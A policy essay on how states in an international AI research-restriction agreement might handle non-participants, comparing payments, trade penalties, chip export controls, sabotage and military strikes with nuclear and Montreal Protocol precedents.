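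Nuclear agreements show the same difference between weak and leading outsiders. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and pressed other governments to join, so its outsiders were weaker than its strongest members. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since January 2021, has no nuclear-armed members. Its supporters hope it will gradually make the weapons less acceptable, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has given up any warheads because of it.

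## What participating states can do about those outside

States that accept a research restriction can pay an outsider to join, penalize it for staying out, refuse to sell it what the research needs, or try to stop the research by sabotage or force. International law leaves them fairly free to use the mild measures but greatly restricts the severe ones.

### What the law allows

A treaty binds only the states that have accepted it, under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). Under Article 35, a state outside the treaty takes on a duty only if it accepts that duty expressly and in writing.

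A treaty generally binds only the states that join it, but there are exceptions. When states generally follow a practice because they regard it as law, it can become customary law, which also binds states that never signed a treaty. This usually takes years, and a state that objects from the start can avoid being bound. The UN Security Council can act faster. In 2004 its Resolution 1540 required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups, whatever treaties that state had joined. But the United States and China can both veto its resolutions, so the Council could hardly use one against either of them.

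A state can also accept an agreement's rules without joining it. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement with Taiwan for AI, because it makes most of the world's AI chips.

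The law is strictest about force. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The main exceptions are action the Security Council has authorised and self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but a research project that might become dangerous in a few years is far from being one. Participating states can't make strikes on outsiders lawful by agreeing to them among themselves, because under Article 103 the Charter overrides any other treaty.

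### Paying outsiders to join

China and India refused to join the Montreal Protocol until richer countries offered to help with the cost. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund and made part of its first budget conditional on those two countries joining. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund pays the extra cost of complying. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $10 million of new equipment to stop using CFCs, and the equipment will save it $2 million in running costs. The fund would pay $8 million. A committee with equal numbers of members from richer and poorer countries chooses the projects, so the recipients have some control over the money.

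Barrett's model of treaties shows why paying can be worthwhile. In the ten-state example, four states restrain themselves and get 0.5 each. If all ten did so, each would get 6.5, but any state could get 9 by leaving while the others carried on. A payment of 2.5 removes that temptation. Paying all six outsiders would cost the four members 15 in total, or 3.75 each, which leaves each member with

$$6.5 - 3.75 = 2.75$$

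This is much better than 0.5. But a state that takes the payment ends up with 9, so every government would rather be paid than pay. The Montreal Protocol largely avoided arguments over who should pay because one group of countries was so obviously richer than the other. Rich countries competing over AI would find it harder to agree.

In an AI agreement, access to the technology might be worth more than money. Scher and colleagues propose offering new members security and the use of AI infrastructure for permitted purposes. Events in June 2026 suggest that many governments would value this. The Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and the company took the models offline to comply. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) reports that President Macron then pressed the United States at the G7 summit not to keep such systems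 to itself. The offer would matter much less to states that already had good models of their own, which are the most important states to bring in.

Payment also works best when someone can verify the result. Inspectors can see that a factory has replaced its old machines, but they have no comparable way to confirm that a government has kept a promise to host no forbidden research. A fund for research agreements could instead reward access, for example by giving a country chips or laboratory equipment as long as it admits international inspectors. The inspectors would still miss a few researchers working in secret, but the host government would have a reason to look for them.

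### Trade penalties

From 1990, parties to the Montreal Protocol could not buy the controlled chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 they could not sell the chemicals to them. They later stopped importing refrigerators, air conditioners and other products that contained CFCs from non-parties. A non-party could avoid these penalties without joining if it showed that it was following the treaty's rules.

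A penalty like this becomes stronger as more states join. In Barrett's example, a state that joins loses 3.5 and gains 1 from its own restraint, so it is 2.5 better off staying out. If each participating state's market is worth 0.5 to an outsider, the penalty with four members is only 2 and the outsider stays out, but with six members it is 3 and the outsider joins, which raises the penalty for everyone still outside. The hard part is reaching six members, a problem the Montreal Protocol's drafters dealt with by delaying its start until at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

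South Korea is the usual example of a country that joined partly to protect its exports. Every UN member eventually joined, so the penalties very probably helped, but nobody can separate their effect from those of the fund and the cheap substitutes. The parties rarely had to use the penalties, and because every country joined, there is little evidence of what would have happened if a large economy had refused.

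The treaty failed to restrict imports from outside countries of goods that were made with CFCs but did not contain them, such as electronic circuits that factories had cleaned with the chemicals. The parties considered banning these imports but decided in 1993 that this was impractical, since a customs officer could not tell how a factory had cleaned a circuit board. A ban on importing the products of forbidden research would have the same problem, because a medicine or a computer program may contain no sign of the experiment behind it.

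### Closing markets to unsafe AI

Macron's plan to make the Paris Call's principles a condition of market access would pressure companies directly, so it could affect Google and Meta even if the United States never signed. A participating state would also have a strong legal basis for acting, because it would be regulating sales in its own territory.

The Paris Call would need a lot of work before it could serve this purpose. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that developers promised to disclose the known risks of their systems. But Stanciuc points out that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, so a regulator would have no agreed standard for refusing a product. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or system of sanctions. Japan's prime minister stressed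 after the meeting that countries could monitor models in different ways, which would make a common condition harder to write.

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr have proposed a firmer version, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to combine their markets and admit only companies that accept pre-release testing and independent audits. They hope these countries can agree on a common programme before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, and that the United States and China will eventually adopt stronger rules too.

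A hypothetical company shows why participating states need to combine their markets. It earns $60 billion a year, 3% of it from one middle-sized country and 30% from the whole group. Testing and audits would cost it $4 billion a year. If only the one country required them, the company would leave, because it would lose just $1.8 billion a year by doing so. If the whole group required them, leaving would cost $18 billion a year, so the company would comply. But if the group demanded that it give up a new model worth $40 billion a year, it would leave the group's markets too. Participating states can therefore probably use market access to secure testing and audits, but not to halt research that the company considers essential.

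The threat also has to be believable. Hospitals, banks and government offices in the group may depend on the company's products, and their complaints would reach ministers long before the company gave in. European leaders are aware of this dependence. Alliancy's *Emmanuel Macron presse les entreprises d'adopter l'IA… sans cesser d'embaucher des juniors* (2026) quotes Macron admitting in December that it is very hard to make progress without TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and Nvidia.

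Closing a market does not affect systems that nobody sells. A company could use a dangerous model only inside its own laboratories, and a military project or a small private group has no customers to lose. Governments could make audits of a company's unreleased work a condition of selling its other products, but this would apply only to organisations that want to sell something.

The Paris signatories made one promise that goes beyond sales. ABC Color reports that they promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. If courts could then seize a company's assets in participating countries, the company might have to pay for an accident in a laboratory outside them. That could make a large company more careful, but it would hardly affect a group with no assets in those countries.

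### Withholding supplies

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict sales of equipment and materials that a buyer could use for weapons. Their controls made weapons programmes slower and more expensive, but Abdul Qadeer Khan's network evaded the controls for years by ordering parts separately from companies in several countries and setting up production in others, including Malaysia.

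The Nuclear Suppliers Group weakened the reward for joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2008 when, under American pressure, it exempted India from the rule that a buyer must accept inspections of all its nuclear facilities. India could then buy civilian reactors and fuel without joining the treaty or giving up its weapons. Other states outside the treaty could reasonably conclude that they might get the same terms if they waited long enough and became important enough.

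The United States has applied supply controls to AI since October 2022, when it restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It has changed the rules repeatedly. In 2025 it blocked and then allowed sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, and in January 2026 it began to consider sales of the much stronger H200 case by case. The tighter rules of November 2026 also cover chips rented abroad. Renting had been an easy way around the controls because the chips never had to enter China.

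Smuggling is another. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in the previous year, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. The width of that range shows how little outsiders know. Even the lowest figure would be a lot under the draft AI agreement. At the speed assumed in the earlier example of compute accounting, a prohibited training run of $10^{24}$ operations takes about 278,000 chip-hours, so 10,000 chips working together could finish it in

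$$\frac{278{,}000}{10{,}000} \approx 28 \text{ hours}$$

Smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers, so most could not work together like this. Still, controls that let through a few per cent of the supply can slow a rival's whole industry but leave enough chips for one prohibited project.

The American controls are also a poor test of whether limiting supply can enforce an agreement, because Washington has not offered China chips in exchange for accepting limits on research. The draft agreement would provide for such an exchange. Participating states could normally buy AI chips from each other, with inspectors tracking every sale, but would normally refuse to sell them to non-participating states. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need approval from both the United States and China, even when the buyer was a participating state. Non-participating states would also need permission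 to buy other advanced chips.

Limiting chip supplies to states outside the agreement could be effective, since TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced processors and most AI chips are Nvidia designs. But withholding supplies also encourages other countries to make their own, and this has already begun. On 2 December 2026, eight large European companies agreed to cooperate on AI projects, including computing capacity for leading models. Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026) quotes Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, as saying that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technology over the past year. She gave this as a reason to invest where dependence was most dangerous. Within a decade, an agreement could need the cooperation of many more chip suppliers.

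Supply limits are weakest against small projects. An outsider that already has a few dozen chips can keep using them for years, even if participating states refuse to sell it more. In biology, a laboratory may need only ordinary equipment and a few samples. Small projects are also harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find a data centre with 10,000 H100-class chips, but they are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be very hard to find.

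### Iraq, Libya and Iran

Governments have used harsher measures mainly against nuclear programmes, including those of Iraq, Libya and Iran. All three states had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and were suspected of breaking its rules. Their cases are still the best evidence of what sanctions, sabotage and bombing can do, since governments would use the same methods against a state that had not joined a treaty.

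On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack and noted that Iraq had accepted inspections while Israel had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Israel's 1981 air strike destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor but probably made Iraq more determined to build nuclear weapons. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources, found that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the attack. Saddam Hussein secretly started one afterwards. The Iraqis now had to enrich uranium, which was slower and more difficult than using a reactor but easier to hide. Ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon, and the Gulf War and the inspections that followed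 stopped it.

The attack may still have delayed an Iraqi bomb, because Iraq might otherwise have used the reactor to get plutonium sooner. The attack also made the programme harder to see. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria, and no evidence has emerged that Syria started again. A strike can therefore work, perhaps most easily when the target depends on foreign help and has few experts of its own.

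Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in December 2003 without an attack on them. It had been under international sanctions for much of the 1990s because of the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, and its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, wanted trade and investment. Secret talks with Britain and the United States began in March 2003. That October, officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts from Khan's network, which showed Gaddafi how much they knew. The invasion of Iraq may have frightened him too, but he had been trying to end Libya's isolation for several years.

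Gaddafi gave up less than he appeared to when he ended Libya's nuclear program, because Libya had bought a lot of equipment but achieved little with it. In return, most sanctions were lifted and his relations with the West improved. But in 2011 NATO intervened in Libya's civil war, and rebels killed him. North Korea's government publicly said this showed that it should keep its nuclear weapons. An outsider that gives up dangerous research will want to know whether it will still be safe once the other side has what it wanted.

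States have tried nearly every measure against Iran's nuclear programme. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions from 2006. In 2010 Stuxnet, malicious software reportedly developed by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium, but the programme recovered. Sanctions helped to produce an agreement in 2015, in which Iran accepted strict limits and thorough inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018, although inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to the limits, and Iran then began to exceed them.

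Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later, partly to disable the underground plant at Fordow. Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. The strikes damaged the plants, but Iran suspended its cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer establish where all the uranium was. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, so they evidently did not think the first strikes had been enough.

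An AI project would be even harder to destroy in this way. Bombing a data centre would destroy chips the owner might take years to replace, but someone could carry out a copy of a finished model on a few storage drives, and the staff would still know how to train another. A biology laboratory would be quick to rebuild, and bombing it might release the organism the attackers feared.

### Protective actions in the draft agreement

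The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would authorise these harsher measures in advance. In Article I, each party promises to help, or at least not hinder, other parties' reasonable efforts to prevent superintelligence in non-participating states. Article X encourages but does not oblige parties to look for dangerous projects in those states.

Under Article XII of the draft, a party could take "protective actions" if it had credible evidence that any state or group, inside or outside the agreement, was trying to build superintelligence or was about to start. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It could then sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. It would have to publish its reasons and say what would make it stop. It could not annex territory or try to overthrow a government,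 and the other parties would promise not to retaliate.

Scher and colleagues argue that states would act against such a threat whatever a treaty said. If the rules were public, a government that doubted the danger would at least know what it risked. Written rules can also limit an attack in ways that improvised ones might not. These are good reasons to make the rules explicit, but they don't make the attacks lawful. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence, which it claims may require action before a threat has fully developed. A non-participating state keeps its protection under the UN Charter, and the parties' promise not to treat a strike as aggression binds only them. *If Anyone Builds It*, which published an earlier version of the treaty, acknowledges that the drafters are not well versed in international law.

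The draft also makes it too easy to suspect someone of building superintelligence. Its definitions treat any unauthorised AI development above the agreement's limits as an attempt to do so. Dozens of existing models are above the training limit, so a company in a non-participating state could train a fairly ordinary model, without breaking any law that applied to it, and give a foreign state the evidence that Article XII requires for an air attack. The company's purpose would matter very little, although the attacker would still have to show that its action was necessary and proportionate.

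Supervision is weak too. An Executive Council would review each action afterwards and could punish a party that had acted without good reason. In the 2025 draft, the Council starts with only the United States and China, and both must agree to its decisions. Either could apparently block a finding against itself, and they are the two states most able to carry out such attacks. The earlier version had a council of 15 states that decided by majority, which would protect an outsider somewhat better.

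In the earlier version, a withdrawing state had to give 12 months' notice, hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips, and remain subject to protective actions afterwards. This would prevent a country from using its membership to collect chips and then leaving, as North Korea did with nuclear technology. It would also make joining a much bigger decision, so some cautious governments might stay out.

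### Deterrence by sabotage

States might threaten each other's AI projects even without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state raced to build superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it would dominate them or lose control of the system, so they would sabotage the project. Because every state knows this, none has a good reason to race.

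The three describe a series of steps a rival could take. It would start with spying and covert interference, such as damaging a training run without being noticed. It could then move to open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply, and finally to a physical attack. They think the great powers are already close to this situation because large data centres are easy to damage. To keep it stable, they propose that governments explain these steps in advance, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough to tell ordinary AI services from a dangerous project. They would also control chips tightly to keep the technology from terrorists and other small groups.

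Suppose a project costs $K$ and is worth $G$ to the state that completes it, and that rivals stop it with probability $s$. Ignoring any further punishment, the state will go ahead if

$$(1-s)\,G > K$$

When $K = 20$ and the project is worth $G = 100$, rivals must be able to stop at least 80% of such projects to deter the state. If $G$ is 1,000, they must be able to stop 98%. The threat has to be most reliable when the winner expects to dominate everyone else, which is the case that worries rivals most.

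The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear deterrence of the Cold War. But here a state has to act before the danger exists, on evidence about a rival's progress that its spies may have misread, whereas a nuclear state only had to retaliate after an attack that nobody could miss. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, analysts at the research organisation RAND, questioned in 2025 whether such sabotage would work and whether threatening it would make the competition more stable.

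Sabotage can also lead the target to hide its work. A state that expects attacks on its large data centres has good reason to put the next one underground, divide the work among several sites or look for methods that need fewer chips. Iraq reacted in much the same way to the loss of its Osirak reactor. Covert sabotage may also fail to deter, because a government that thinks its training run failed by accident learns nothing about its rival's determination.

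### Mistakes and escalation

Accidental failures are common in large training runs. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training one of its Llama 3 models, or nearly eight a day, mostly because of faulty hardware. A saboteur could disguise an attack as one of these failures. But a government that expected sabotage might also mistake an ordinary fault for an attack and retaliate against an innocent country. AI systems that attack computers by themselves add to this risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but at a military data centre during a crisis, could easily look like an attack by a hostile state.

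Governments have also attacked targets on poor evidence. In August 1998 the United States destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan, partly because a soil sample seemed to contain an ingredient of nerve gas. The US government never produced convincing public proof that the factory had made any. That December, American and British aircraft bombed Iraq because it had obstructed weapons inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite this operation as a precedent for protective actions, but Coe and Vaynman reported that Iraq had suspended its forbidden programmes by 1996. The inspectors left before the bombing and could not return for four years.

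The risk of war also changes the calculation. If a single superintelligence would be as bad as a large nuclear war, as If Anyone Builds It suggests, a strike makes a catastrophe less likely only when

$$q \times x \times s > w$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the target is a forbidden project, $x$ is the chance that it would produce superintelligence if left alone, $s$ is the chance that the strike would prevent this, and $w$ is the chance that the strike would start a nuclear war. The figures below are invented.

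| Target | $q$ | $x$ | $s$ | Risk removed | Risk added ($w$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centre in a weak state | 80% | 20% | 70% | 11% | 0.2% |
| Large data centre in a nuclear-armed state | 80% | 20% | 50% | 8% | 10% |
| Small hidden group in a weak state | 20% | 1% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

On these figures, only the first strike reduces the total risk. Nuclear weapons protect the second target, so Article XII would deter weak outsiders much better than it would deter the states most able to build superintelligence. The third strike would not reduce the risk because the attackers would probably target the wrong building, and the group inside would probably achieve nothing.

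The calculation leaves out the people the strike would kill and the possible loss of inspectors, both of which count against attacking. It also depends heavily on $x$, and experts disagree about its value. Someone who shares LeCun's view might put it at 0.1% even for the large data centre. The first strike would then remove a risk of less than 0.06% and add one of 0.2%. Two governments could draw opposite conclusions about whether to bomb from the same satellite photograph, and the government whose data centre it was would almost certainly choose the lower estimate of $x$.

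Detecting and stopping small projects in outside states falls mostly to those states' own police and scientific institutions. Staff at a local university are more likely to notice a former colleague ordering strange equipment than a foreign government is to spot the project by satellite. Participating states can make these institutions' help more likely by offering their governments money, training and access to safe technology in return, even if those governments refuse to join the treaty. A government is unlikely to pass on what its universities notice if a foreign state has just bombed one of its laboratories.
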